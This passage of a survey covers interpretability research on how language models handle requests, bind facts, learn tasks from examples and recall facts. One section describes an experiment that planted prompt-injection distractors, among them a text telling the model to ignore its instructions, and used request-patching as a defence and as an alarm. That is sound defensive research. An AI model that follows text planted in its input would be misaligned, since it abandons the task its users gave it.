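| Variable binding | 3 | The quantity of one item, such as the cups of flour in a recipe |
| Induction | 1 | The start of the string that followed an earlier copy of a random string |
| Type hints | 3 | The variable in a piece of Python code that has the type a function needs |

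Each prompt corresponds to a small table and a query. For one story, the table lists Valencia as the city, Christopher as the main character and veterinarian as his job, and the query is for the entry whose role is "city". This shared format let the researchers run and interpret the same experiment on stories, code and translations.

The main rule is that every request in a task must make sense for every context in it. Existing collections of factual questions break this rule, because a question about an athlete's sport has no answer for a country. Within one context, different requests must also have different answers, each a single token, so that the next token shows which request the model carried out. Factual recall fits the format less well than the other tasks, because the person or country counts as the context and the answer isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from what the model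 learned in training.

### Patching a question from one story into another

Suppose the first prompt tells a story about Alice in London and asks for the city. The second tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. Both end with "The answer is" and an opening quotation mark. The experimenter patches the residual stream at the final token, after some layer, from the first prompt into the second. Later layers can still attend to everything earlier in the second prompt, including Bob, Paris and the question about the name. The patched vector is their only source of information about the first prompt.

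Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the two contexts and $R_1$ and $R_2$ the two requests. Then $R_1(C_1)$ is "London", $R_2(C_2)$ is "Bob", and $R_1(C_2)$, the first question applied to the second story, is "Paris". Variengien and Winsor repeated the experiment at every layer with 100 random pairs of prompts per task. In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, the question-answering prompts gave three outcomes:

| Where the vector goes in | Answer | In the example |
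|---|---|---|
| Before layer 13 | $R_2(C_2)$ | Bob |
| Around layers 15 and 16 | $R_1(C_2)$ | Paris |
| After layer 27 | $R_1(C_1)$ | London |

As with the Louvre and Colosseum prompts, the architecture guarantees only the first and last outcomes, at the two ends of the network. In between, the model answered "Paris", which is the wrong answer to both original prompts, when it could have switched directly from "Bob" to "London" or produced nonsense. The pasted vector must therefore carry the first question without imposing the first answer. Variengien and Winsor call this effect request-patching. Where the effect was strongest, the model answered the pasted question as accurately as it normally answers questions.

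They mark the three regions with three layers. $L_1$ is the last layer at which the second prompt's own answer keeps more than 80% of its usual probability, $L_2$ is the layer at which request-patching works best, and $L_3$ is the first layer at which the first prompt's answer exceeds 80%. The 80% threshold is arbitrary. The paper's written definitions swap the answers for $L_1$ and $L_3$, but its plots and results match the order given here.

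In Pythia-2.8b, the accuracy of request-patching jumps from zero to its full value between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor suspect that the model processes the question over several layers at the positions of the question's words, rather than at layer 15, and that attention then copies the result to the final token. Patching the final token only shows when the result arrives there. Variengien accordingly describes $L_2$ as an interface between understanding the request and retrieving the answer.

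### How far the pattern extends

Variengien and Winsor analysed only the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was right more than 70% of the time. They scored each one by the normalised probability of $R_1(C_2)$. A score of 100% means that the patched model gives "Paris" as much probability as the intact model usually gives a correct answer. The score exceeded 70% in 98 combinations and 90% in 56. Each score comes from the best layer for that combination, so a high score shows that at least one layer works, but not how many do. In the plots for question answering, every model has a span of suitable layers somewhere between 40% and 80% of the way through. Fine-tuning Falcon to follow instructions did not move its span.

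Request-patching also worked between prompts with different layouts. When the researchers took the vector from a prompt with the question before the story and pasted it into one with the question after the story, the model still carried out the first prompt's request. The vector therefore represents something about the question's meaning, not only its position or the words around it.

In most models, the best layer for induction came earlier than for the other tasks, which makes sense because the request is only a string to look up. In Llama 2 70B, however, the best layers for every task, including induction, fell between 39 and 43, out of 80. The researchers don't know whether this is due to the model's size or some detail of its architecture. Falcon 40B, the next largest model, showed no such concentration.

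The clearest exception is induction in large models, where request-patching worked poorly. Variengien and Winsor suggest, but haven't tested, that the task is too simple to need two separate stages. One set of heads could bring the string to the final token while another searches for its earlier copy, with several such sets working in parallel at overlapping depths. No layer would then hold the request before retrieval begins.

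They also scored the two-step account as a causal abstraction, averaging the share of correct predictions at $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$. After normalisation, 91 of the 106 combinations scored above 85%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose $L_1$ and $L_3$ as layers where the predicted answer already dominates. With perfect scores at those two layers, a combination needs only 55% at $L_2$ to average 85%, so the separate results for $L_2$ are more informative.

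### Inside the layers of Pythia-2.8b

To find out whether this division into two steps also holds for smaller parts, Variengien and Winsor studied the heads and MLPs of Pythia-2.8b on question answering. They used path patching to measure each part's direct effect, which is the contribution it makes to the correct answer's score without going through any later part. They took the replacement values from prompts with a different question. For each prompt, they listed the parts responsible for more than 3% of the total effect.

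On average, the lists for two prompts shared only 18% of their parts. Measurement noise explains little of this low overlap, because lists for the same prompt, measured repeatedly with different alternative prompts, shared 73% to 83%. The overlap was higher between prompts that asked the same question, at 56% for the time of day, 33% for the character's name, 28% for the occupation and 23% for the city.

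Some heads respond to individual cities. When the city is Valencia, head 20.3 attends to it and raises its score, but the head contributes almost nothing for other cities. Another head does the same for Cusco. The heads that deliver the answer can therefore change with the city's name, even when the question and the wording around it stay the same. Variengien and Winsor conclude that handling the request and retrieving the answer divide cleanly between layers, but not between individual heads and MLPs.

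They also checked whether request-patching makes the model retrieve in its usual way or forces it into an artificial state. They pasted vectors from prompts that asked for the character's name into prompts that asked for the season. The name's average probability became 0.69, and the season's fell almost to zero. They compared the patched model with an intact one given the same stories followed by the name question. On average, heads contributed 11% less after patching and MLPs 5% more. The lists of important parts overlapped by 57%, so the patched and intact models matched more closely in the average size of contributions than in which parts were important.

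Attention alone didn't account for the effect. When the researchers left the stream unchanged and forced every head to attend as it would for the name question, the name's probability reached only 0.14. The MLPs contributed 26% less than in the intact model. The researchers speculate that the late MLPs may still have had access to the original question and worked against an answer that didn't fit it.

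These results reverse the usual expectation that finer parts give a better explanation. For every city, the request reaches the final token by layer 16, and later layers then find the answer. An explanation by heads would need separate entries for Valencia and Cusco. A head-level circuit averaged over cities might match no single prompt, a problem that also affected the averages over ABBA and BABA sentences in GPT-2 small. An explanation by layers avoids this problem because it merges many head-level routes into one unit, but for the same reason researchers can't use it to learn why the model fails on a particular city.

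The finer study covers only the last step before the output, in one model on one task. Its measure excludes any part that raises the scores of all plausible names regardless of the story. The study shows that head-level explanations of retrieval can be fragmented, but not that they always are.

### Overwriting a planted instruction

Variengien and Winsor then used request-patching against prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a model's input to make it abandon its task. They inserted a distractor into each story to make the model name a wrong city. A person checked one clean prompt that asked for the city, and the researchers pasted its final token's vector at $L_2$ into every untrusted prompt.

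The distractor that misled the larger model, Pythia-12b, was a Russian sentence, repeated seven times, stating that the story took place in another city. The distractor that misled Pythia-410m was a statement that a further story was set in another city. A control text telling the model to ignore its instructions misled neither model.

| Accuracy, before → after patching | Pythia-410m | Pythia-12b |
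|---|---|---|
| No distractor | 97% → 100% | 100% → 98% |
| Control text | 100% → 100% | 100% → 98.5% |
| Distractor for the small model | 0% → 70.5% | 90.5% → 89.5% |
| Distractor for the large model | 84% → 100% | 15.5% → 97.5% |

Replacing the request helps even though the planted text is in the story. Variengien guesses that the model treats this distractor as a request of its own, roughly to repeat whatever followed a certain phrase before. If so, pasting in the clean request would overwrite the distractor's request.

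The method needs no correct answers for the untrusted prompts, but the operator must know the request in advance. In this test, the request was always for the city. The method does not guarantee that the model reads the rest of the text properly. The researchers tested two models with a few hand-made distractors and one-token answers, and did not compare the method with other defences. To handle real requests to translate or summarise a text, the method would need a way to keep the request in place over many output tokens, which the researchers leave to future work.

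The method worked less well as an alarm. The test flags an untrusted prompt if pasting in the clean request changes its answer, or if pasting its request into the clean prompt changes the clean prompt's answer. Either change suggests that the model may have been doing something other than answering the question. With Pythia-12b and its distractor, the test flagged 94% of cases, compared with 6% of prompts with no distractor. But when the planted city was also the correct answer, it flagged only 36% of cases, and it flagged 21% of prompts containing the harmless control text. The researchers can't tell whether the test failed or whether the model really works differently when the distractor and the question lead to the same answer.

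### How models mark which facts belong together

Request-patching identifies when a request becomes available for retrieval, but it doesn't show how the model has organised the text it retrieves from. Retrieval is fairly simple when a story has one city, but if Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, the model also has to keep track of which country goes with which person.

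Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that models attach a binding ID to each item. In a context that pairs Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, each pair would share an ID, and a model asked about Bob would retrieve the country with his ID. Their experiments replace the residual stream at chosen tokens in all layers at once and keep the rest of the context fixed. This localises information by token position but not by layer, the reverse of testing one layer at a time at the final token. Feng and Steinhardt describe their approach as coarser than the study of circuits.

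The researchers tested two predictions, mainly on LLaMA 30B. The first was that replacing the activations at "France" with those of a country that was also listed first in another text would make the model connect Alice with the new country, and it did. The second was that changing the position information attached to the two items, so that they appeared to have swapped places, would make little difference, because the model matches IDs and not locations. This prediction also held, apart from a general preference for countries that seemed to come later.

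They then found that an ID behaves like a vector added to the item's own representation. If $f_A(a)$ represents country $a$ and $b_A(k)$ is the ID of the $k$-th pair, the activation at the country is

$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples to estimate the second country's ID minus the first's, $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. They added this difference at the first country and subtracted it at the second, which should exchange the IDs. Accuracy on the original questions dropped from at least 99% to 3% or less, as expected if the model now connects Alice with Thailand. Exchanging the people's IDs as well restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect.

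The same IDs seem to serve several tasks. With three people and three countries, chance is about 33%. The model answered 88% of questions correctly when the researchers removed the IDs and put back the task's own, 71% with IDs from a task about coloured shapes, and 47% with IDs from short biographies. The effect was stronger in larger models of the Pythia and LLaMA families. In one multiple-choice task, however, the model combined each pair directly, without separate IDs.

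### What the final token carries

In the post, Variengien asks whether models first turn a request into a binding ID to look for. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found something close to this in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what a character believes a container holds.

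Suppose the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the answer is coffee. A second story introduces the characters in the opposite order, with new drinks, and its answer is the first drink, tea. Pasting the final token's stream from the second story into the original after layer 56 makes the model answer "tea", but pasting it between layers 34 and 52 makes the model answer "beer", the first drink in the original story. At those earlier layers, the final token seems to hold a pointer to the first drink, which the model has not yet followed. Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a lookback. The model stores one copy of some reference information beside a word it may need later and another at the token where it will use that word, and attention matches the two.

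The experiment is very similar to request-patching and produces a very similar sequence of answers, but it changes the interpretation of the middle layers. By then the model may have already worked out which item to fetch, so the final token may no longer hold the question itself. ORION's stories can't separate these possibilities well, because when a story has only one city, the model can find it by its type. Prakash and colleagues used only 80 cases per experiment, all of which the model answered correctly. They report matching results in two other models, the larger with 405 billion parameters.

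A pointer based on order works less well in longer lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed pairs of prompts in which three kinds of information lead to three different answers. The original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The other says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The experimenter pastes the final token's stream from the second prompt into the first, at the last layer before retrieval starts:

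| What the model uses | Answer in the original prompt |
|---|---|
| Order: the second pair | Jam |
| The name in the question: Ann | Ale |
| A direct pointer to the answer: pie | Pie |

In lists of 20 groups, the small model gemma-2-2b-it relied mainly on order for groups at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, order determined only about 20% of its answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. There the model also used the name in the question when the answer came late in its group, and the direct pointer when it came early.

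Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula for the score of the item in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups indicated by order, by the name and by the direct pointer. Order contributes a bell curve around $i_P$, which is widest for groups in the middle of the list. Each of the other two terms raises the score of one group. The fitted formula matched the model's probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical. A version that put all the probability on $i_P$ scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all items alike. But that is a harsh baseline, and the bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84.

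The team found the three kinds of information in all nine models it tested, which ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Patching the whole stream at one layer was enough to separate them, because the team had designed the prompts so that each kind of information would produce a different answer. Better prompts made it unnecessary to patch smaller parts of the model, which a researcher might have expected to need.

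Layer-level experiments can also separate the steps of tasks with compound instructions, which are not among the tasks in ORION. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four models examples of two-step tasks, such as replacing "fast" with its opposite and capitalising the result. They then blocked each model's access to the examples from a chosen layer onwards. When they blocked it from an intermediate layer, the model could often produce "slow" but not "Slow", which suggests it had picked up the first step but not yet the second. Some steps are easier to isolate than others. In Llama-3.1-8B, pasting vectors from the combined task into prompts for a single step recovered 92% of the benefit of worked examples for finding opposites, but only 24% for capitalising.

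### Heads that select items from a list

Later work on lists found more order among heads than the Pythia-2.8b study might suggest. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B a list followed by an instruction, such as to find the fruit. Certain heads, mostly in the middle layers, attend from the final token to the items that fit. The researchers saved these heads' queries, which determine what a head attends to, and pasted them into a prompt with a different list and an instruction to find the vehicle. The model then usually chose the fruit in the new list.

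Patching one head was often too weak to change the answer, because other heads compensated. The team therefore used an optimisation procedure to find a small set of heads that worked together. For picking one item by its type, it selected 79 heads, about 1.5% of the total. Pasting their queries produced the predicted choice in 86% of test cases. The same heads worked almost as well for finding people by profession (84%), less well for nationality (50%), and almost never for rhymes (4%). Disabling them reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while disabling 79 random heads left it at 99.6%. Counting the matching items relied much less on such heads, since accuracy stayed near 90% after disabling the 64 selected for that task.

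So a fairly small set of heads can handle many requests, at least for choosing from lists. This is consistent with the city-specific heads in Pythia-2.8b. Variengien and Winsor looked only at components that write directly to the output, but heads in the middle layers can select an item before later components write it to the output. The models and prompts also differ.

The set of heads no longer explains retrieval well when the instruction comes before the list. Pasting the heads' queries into such prompts had almost no effect. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model instead checks each item as it reads it and stores a mark on those that fit. To test this, they replaced each item's representation with one from a prompt with a different instruction. Only one item's new representation came from a prompt where that item had been the right answer. They also pasted in the residual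 stream at the final tokens from yet another prompt. When they did this in the early to middle layers, the model chose the marked item, although it fitted neither the original instruction nor the pasted one. When the instruction came after the list, planted marks had little influence.

A model that reads the question first thus has a second way to retrieve the answer, doing much of the processing at the items before it reaches the final token. Request-patching still worked on ORION's stories when the question came first. If the models had relied only on marks made while reading, they should still have given the character's name after a request for the city was patched in. Sen Sharma and colleagues likewise found their heads partly active in question-first prompts. They think the two methods run in parallel, with the marks usually dominant when the instruction comes first.

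## Few-shot tasks, explained both by layers and by heads

ORION's prompts state the request, but language models can also infer a task from examples. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model continues with "Yellow", although the prompt never asks for a colour or contains the answer. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot learning, because the model picks up the task from a few examples in its context while its weights stay the same.

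In 2023, two groups independently looked for the inferred task inside the model. Hendel, Geva and Globerson looked in the whole residual stream at one layer (*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*), while Todd, Li and colleagues looked in the outputs of a few attention heads (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*). Both groups used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and some of the same tasks, such as finding antonyms and capital cities. This overlap allows an unusually close comparison of layer-level and head-level explanations of the same behaviour.

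### A task vector taken from one layer

Hendel and colleagues start from the hypothesis that the model works in two stages. The first $L$ layers compress the examples $S$ into a vector $\theta(S)$, and the remaining layers apply that vector to the query $x$. If $T$ is the whole model and $f$ the second stage, then

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\theta(S))$$

An ordinary run doesn't separate the stages, because the early layers can read the query and the late layers can look back at the examples. The team's procedure closes both routes:

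1. Run the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →".
2. Save the residual stream at the last arrow after layer $L$. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on the real query alone, "Corn →", and replace the stream at the arrow after layer $L$ with the saved vector.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the answer is "Yellow".

The team tried this on 18 tasks in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, using separate data to choose the best $L$ for each model. The models kept about 80–90% of their few-shot accuracy when the vector replaced the examples, but reached only 10–20% without the vector or the examples. The best layer was at a similar intermediate position in all the models, although they have 28 to 60 layers.

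These averages hide large differences between tasks. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed only if it performs close to few-shot prompting and better than a prompt without examples. By that standard, some of Hendel and colleagues' own vectors failed, as their results for Pythia-2.8b show:

| Task | No examples | Task vector | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
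| Person to native language | 0% | 82% | 82% |
| Upper case to lower case | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 8% | 76% | 82% |
| English to Spanish | 10% | 26% | 76% |
| English to French | 16% | 28% | 60% |
| Letter to previous letter | 1% | 22% | 48% |

Sometimes the vector did better than the examples. Pythia-12b named the next letter of the alphabet 96% of the time with the vector and 76% with the examples.

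In a normal prompt, the late layers can still attend to the examples, so the team also tested whether the vector prevails when it conflicts with them. They gave the model examples of picking the last item in a list and pasted in the vector for picking the first. The model picked the first item 78% of the time. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector came from "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The vector therefore dominates, though the main experiment may have lost some accuracy because the late layers couldn't use the examples as they usually do.

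Researchers can try to read a task vector by passing it through the model's output matrix, as if it were the stream after the last layer. In LLaMA 13B, the highest-scoring words for the French-to-English vector included "English" and "translate", neither of which appeared in the prompt. In Pythia-12b, the same method gave "in", "and" and "m". Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain how the model forms or uses the vector.

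### A function vector built from a few heads

Todd and colleagues began with something close to a task vector. They averaged the final token's residual stream over many antonym prompts and added the average to GPT-J's stream at layer 12 while the model processed a single new word. The model then gave the word's antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger effect, they looked for the heads that carry the task to the final token:

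1. Run the model on 100 prompts for task $t$, each with ten examples, and average the output of every head at the final token. Call the average for head $j$ of layer $\ell$ $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and run the model on these prompts.
3. In that run, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
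4. Average the rise over prompts and tasks, rank the heads by it, and keep the top few as the set $\mathcal{A}$.
5. Sum the averages of those heads to get the function vector, $v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$.
6. Add $v_t$ to the stream at the final token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

$\mathcal{A}$ contains the same heads for every task, and only their average outputs differ. The team used 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. Each head has a small effect on its own, and even the strongest in GPT-J raised the probability of the right answer by only about five percentage points on average.

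| Accuracy on six tasks | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J with the layer average added | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J with the function vector added | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B with the function vector added | 96.5% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries the model answers correctly when it has ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its existing ability the vector restores. On 34 further tasks, with no examples in the prompt, the vector gave 46.1% accuracy in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J it had little effect on a few tasks, including judging the sentiment of a film review, finding synonyms and naming an athlete's sport.

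The vector also works in text that looks nothing like a list of examples. When GPT-J completed the phrase "The word 'x', means", adding the antonym vector raised the share of antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%. With the English-to-French vector, the model sometimes translated the word and then continued in French.

One might suspect that $v_t$ is only an offset that moves the vector of one word to that of another. Todd and colleagues rule this out for antonyms with a short argument. If adding $v$ turned "big" into "small", it would also have to turn "small" into "big", so that

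$$w + v = w' \quad\text{and}\quad w' + v = w$$

Together these give $v = 0$ and $w = w'$, but "big" and "small" are different words. Later layers must therefore perform part of the task. Consistent with this, the vector had almost no effect when the team added it in roughly the last third of the network, where too few layers remained to carry out the task.

### Comparing the two accounts

Both groups place the inferred task in the early-middle or middle layers, which roughly matches the request-patching results. They seem to disagree about whether a set of heads or a whole layer captures the task better. When GPT-J was given no examples, Todd and colleagues restored 57.5% of its performance with ten heads but only 9.5% with a layer average. Hendel and colleagues kept most of the same model's few-shot accuracy using a whole layer.

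The results most likely differ because the two groups insert their vectors differently. Hendel and colleagues replace the residual stream at one position, which removes whatever the model had computed there. Todd and colleagues add to the stream, so when they add a layer average, everything else that few-shot prompts share gets mixed into the new prompt's contents. Hendel and colleagues also chose the best layer for each model, while Todd and colleagues used a fixed depth when comparing layers with heads. Neither group tested both kinds of vector with both procedures, so their results don't show whether layers or heads are the better unit.

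Later descriptions have blurred this difference. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes a task vector as one that researchers average over many prompts and then add to the residual stream. This description fits the layer average in Todd and colleagues' comparison, not the vector Hendel and colleagues tested.

The accounts also support different predictions. The layer-level account predicts that replacing the residual stream at layer $L$ will change which task the model performs, regardless of which parts of the model wrote to the stream. But it doesn't identify which parts to remove to stop the model learning from examples, or where those parts get their information.

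The head-level account at least partly answers both questions. It predicts that removing the heads in $\mathcal{A}$ will damage few-shot learning. It also traces the information one step back, because these heads attend from the final token mainly to the answers in the examples ("Red" and "Green" in the fruit prompt).

But the head-level explanation depends on how heads are ranked and how many are kept. In GPT-J, accuracy levelled off at about ten heads for most tasks but kept rising for some. Because Todd and colleagues averaged each head's effect over tasks, a head that matters for only one task may rank too low. They also restored one head at a time, which can miss heads like the "Nobel" head in Heimersheim and Nanda's example, and they didn't rank MLPs.

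The function vector is also partly an artefact of the method, since it combines outputs that the heads normally write at different layers and inserts them all at one layer. This seems to do little harm. When the team instead added each head's average at its own layer, GPT-J performed about as well on most tasks, though worse on the French task and better on the past-tense task.

### Induction heads as a rival explanation

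In an earlier paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that a different kind of head, the induction head, performs most in-context learning in large models. Some models also use induction heads to detect repeated names.

An induction head that only copies can't answer "Yellow" if the word isn't in the prompt. The hypothesis therefore concerns looser matching. The strict rule completes $[A][B]\dots[A]$ with $[B]$, while the loose rule completes $[A^*][B^*]\dots[A]$ with $[B]$, where $A^*$ and $B^*$ only resemble $A$ and $B$. The team found heads in a model with 13 billion parameters that seemed to follow both rules. One of them copied random sequences and also handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit.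 From each colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type.

Most of the evidence came from 34 models the team followed through training. Early on, each model with more than one layer became much better at using its context, and induction heads formed at the same time. A one-layer model normally can't form them, because an induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The team changed the architecture to mix each token's key with the previous token's, which makes the earlier head unnecessary. One-layer models then improved in the same way, and deeper models improved sooner.

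In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The team had no such ablations for its large models and described the evidence there as correlational.

They compared the model's average loss (its prediction error) on the 500th token of a text with its average loss on the 50th, which shows how much easier prediction becomes as the context grows. This score differs from few-shot accuracy because a model can improve it by reusing names and phrases from earlier in a document, which is very different from inferring a rule from ten examples.

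### Removing each kind of head

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested the two explanations against each other in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, the model reads a random sequence of tokens twice. The score is the share of a head's attention, during the second reading, that goes to the token that followed the current one in the first reading. The function-vector score is the causal effect that Todd and colleagues used to rank heads.

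The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score had no heads in common in seven models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. However, the scores are correlated. In most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and vice versa.

This correlation matters when researchers remove heads. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of the heads with averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, as earlier studies had found. They then repeated the test but spared any induction head that was also among the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector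 heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop. The gap between the two effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

The order reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is how much a model benefits from a longer context. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced that benefit more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using the same name for two abilities.

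The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose these heads by how much they improve answers on few-shot tasks, which the main test also measures, whereas they chose induction heads by where they attend in random text. They used different tasks for scoring and for most of the testing, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that induction heads remain essential for other kinds of learning from context. The models had to learn the structure of artificial token sequences. With all induction heads set to zero, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model of 3 billion did only somewhat better than chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did little or no damage. That control doesn't account for heads that belong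 to both kinds, the problem Yin and Steinhardt had found in earlier ablations.

Some function-vector heads may also develop from induction heads. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a head change in the other direction. They speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. This would fit with few-shot accuracy starting to rise when induction heads appear, long before function-vector heads do, but it doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. Alternatively, the heads that changed may do several jobs, and their induction scores may fall because their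 attention is divided among those jobs. To test the first idea, researchers could suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still develop.

The same study found that the head-level method works poorly in Pythia-2.8b. Adding a function vector to prompts with shuffled answers restored most of the few-shot accuracy in most of the models, but not in this one. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the unusually small vectors inside its heads may be the cause. Hendel and colleagues' layer-level vector kept about 87% of the same model's accuracy, averaged over their 18 tasks. The prompts and tasks differ, but the results are consistent with the inferred task being present in the residual stream and the top 2% of heads carrying too little of it.

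### When one vector is not enough

Both 2023 studies used simple tasks, and Hendel and colleagues expected that harder ones might need more than a single vector. Todd and colleagues' experiments with compound tasks point the same way. They built a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list" by arithmetic:

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last item}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first item}}$$

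In GPT-J, this sum produced the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a function vector extracted from examples of the full task and 32% for the examples themselves. The method failed at translating the last word into French, where accuracy was 6% with the sum and 45% with the examples. It also did poorly at translation in a larger model, Llama 2 70B, where accuracy was 17% with the sum, 13% with an extracted function vector, and 84% with the examples.

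Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, offer a theory of why one vector may fall short. They conjecture that a task vector acts like a single example, made by blending all the examples in the prompt. They derive this for a simplified transformer that has no MLPs and learns to predict $y = Wx$ from pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. Given $n$ pairs, an attention layer in this model can estimate the unknown matrix as

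$$W' \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

and apply it to the query. The sum can have a rank as high as $n$, meaning that its outputs can vary in up to $n$ independent directions. A task vector replaces the pairs with one blended pair $(X\beta, Y\beta)$, where the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the original inputs and outputs and $\beta$ holds the weights of the blend. The estimate becomes

$$W' \propto (Y\beta)(X\beta)^\top$$

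which has rank one, so every query produces some multiple of the same output vector $Y\beta$.

To test the prediction, Dong and colleagues designed one-to-one mappings that no rank-one rule can carry out, and report that task vectors also fail on them in real language models. However, the theory matches practice only loosely. Taken literally, a rank-one rule couldn't map different countries to their capitals either, because all its outputs would point in the same direction. Real models can do this with a task vector, presumably because their later layers already store the capitals and the vector only has to trigger retrieval. Dong and colleagues also improved on the standard method across a range of tasks by inserting several vectors into prompts that still contained examples.

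## Factual recall, from layers down to neurons

A task vector for "country to capital" can only work if the model has already learned the capitals. Researchers study how models retrieve such facts by giving them prompts like "The Space Needle is in the city of", which a model completes with "Seattle". They call the Space Needle the subject, "is in the city of" the relation and "Seattle" the attribute. Between 2022 and 2024, several teams tried to explain this behaviour using smaller and smaller parts of the model, from blocks of layers to attention and MLP sublayers, single heads and finally neurons.

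### Tracing a fact to the middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the prompt normally and save every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the subject's token vectors before the first layer, so that the model loses information about the subject.
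3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its saved value and record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

The team used 1,000 facts that the model knew, with ten noise samples for each. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the normal run and 8.5% in the noisy one, a loss of about 18.6 percentage points. The table shows the average recovery at the places where it was largest, with one weaker result for comparison.

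| What the experimenter restores | Token | Recovery, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after layer 15 | Last of the subject | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs, centred on layer 17 | Last of the subject | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last of the subject | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs, centred on layer 32 | Last of the prompt | 8.0 |

The paper's appendix gives a lower figure for the first row, equivalent to about 6.5 points. As with the Louvre and Colosseum prompts, late-layer activations at the end of the prompt were bound to matter. The new finding was the strong effect in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. The model splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so that token is "le". It is the first position where the model can use the whole name.

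Restoring the output of a single MLP had almost no effect, so the team restored ten consecutive layers at a time, about a fifth of the network. They concluded that the decisive information accumulates over several layers. The well-known result about middle-layer MLPs is therefore coarser than a layer-level account, because it covers a range of layers without showing what each one contributes.

To test whether the MLPs process the subject, the team restored the stream at the last subject token but held the MLPs there to their outputs from the noisy run. Restoring an early layer now had little effect, while restoring a later one worked almost as well as before. The MLPs in between must therefore compute something from the subject that later layers need. Freezing the attention sublayers in the same way did not cause this change. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs take in a representation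 of the subject and output properties stored in their weights, and that attention then copies these properties to the end of the prompt.

The pattern was similar in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, although early attention seemed more important in both. Some facts didn't fit it. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and recalling the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters didn't depend on the word "Electric".

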